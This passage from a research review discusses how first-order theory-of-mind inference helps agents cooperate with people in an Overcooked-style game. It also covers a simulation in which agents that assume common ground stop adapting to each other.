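The clearest evidence involving people concerns first-order reasoning. In *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind*, Lim, Tio and Ong (2020) built two agents that planned their own tasks in the same way for a game based on Overcooked. One ignored its partner's intentions. The other used Bayes' rule to infer from its partner's last move which task the partner was heading for, and gave up its own task if the partner wanted the same one and was closer to it.

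The experimenters randomly assigned 111 participants to play, without talking, with one of the agents or with another person. Each played five kitchens for 500 time steps. A dish earned 150 points if a player served it at once, and a point less for every step of delay. The table shows how much the team's score rose when an agent that inferred goals replaced one that did not, while the kind of partner stayed the same.

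| Partner | Gain per kitchen | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 121.8 | 69.7 to 173.9 |
| An agent that infers goals | 60.9 | 50.2 to 71.6 |
| An agent that does not | 26.8 | 16.5 to 37.1 |

This study follows the design described at the start of the section, with the same kitchens, the same kind of partner, one change to the agent and a shared score. First-order inference helped with every partner, and it helped most when the partner was a person. Pairs of people still scored highest. Some of them worked out that one person could chop onions while the other collected them from across the chopping board, a strategy that neither agent could learn.

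The gain seems to come from avoiding wasted trips. It was largest in kitchens where the tasks were far apart and two agents heading for the same one was most wasteful. In simulations with up to four agents, each extra agent that inferred goals also helped more when the team was larger.

Two of these first-order agents cooperated well, but two ToM-1 agents in Mu and colleagues' kitchen nearly always failed. The layouts probably explain much of the difference. Lim and colleagues' agents settle conflicts by distance, so if one is nearer, both reach the same conclusion about who should give way. Mu and colleagues made their kitchen fully symmetrical, which removes that cue. Before adding another order of reasoning, a designer can therefore check whether distance, a fixed role or a rule such as "keep right" would settle who goes first.

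Lim and colleagues did not test a second-order agent, which could consider what the person expects it to do next. Such an agent might set off early towards a task to make its intention obvious. An experiment that added this ability but kept the same kitchens and human partners would show whether second-order reasoning helps people as well as simulated senders.

### Cooperating without an active model

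Partners may need to model each other less as they get used to working together, for example once a pair in the Tacit Communication Game has settled on a code.

Van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn simulated this change in *Common Ground Provides a Mental Shortcut in Agent-Agent Interaction* (2024). They define common ground as information that two partners share and know that they share, which is a much weaker condition than common knowledge. Their agents played The Game, in which two players silently try to get rid of 98 numbered cards on piles that count up or down. Playing many cards at once can block the partner, but waiting can make a player's own cards unplayable. Each agent responded to its partner's moves by adjusting how readily it played extra cards.

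An agent assumed common ground and stopped adjusting when it no longer noticed its adjustments changing its partner's behaviour or the score. Pairs that reached this point together kept scoring 87 to 90 cards, even though every game used a freshly shuffled deck. They outscored pairs that played only for themselves, but by only about 2.6 cards, judging by the reported test statistics.

Van der Meulen and colleagues describe the adjustments as theory of mind. By this report's definitions, they are closer to zero-order learning, because the agent tracks how its partner plays without representing any beliefs or goals. The simulation therefore shows that partners can stop adapting once they have a stable routine. The same logic would apply to replacing reasoning about beliefs with a routine, but the simulation does not show this directly.

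Stopping too early is risky. If one agent wrongly assumed common ground while the other was still changing, the pair slowly drifted towards playing for themselves and the score fell. If both were wrong, this happened rapidly. The agents could recover only by paying attention to each other again, but an agent that has stopped watching its partner can't notice that it needs to. A practical agent would need to keep checking its partner's behaviour against its expectations, even when it no longer uses a detailed model to choose its moves.
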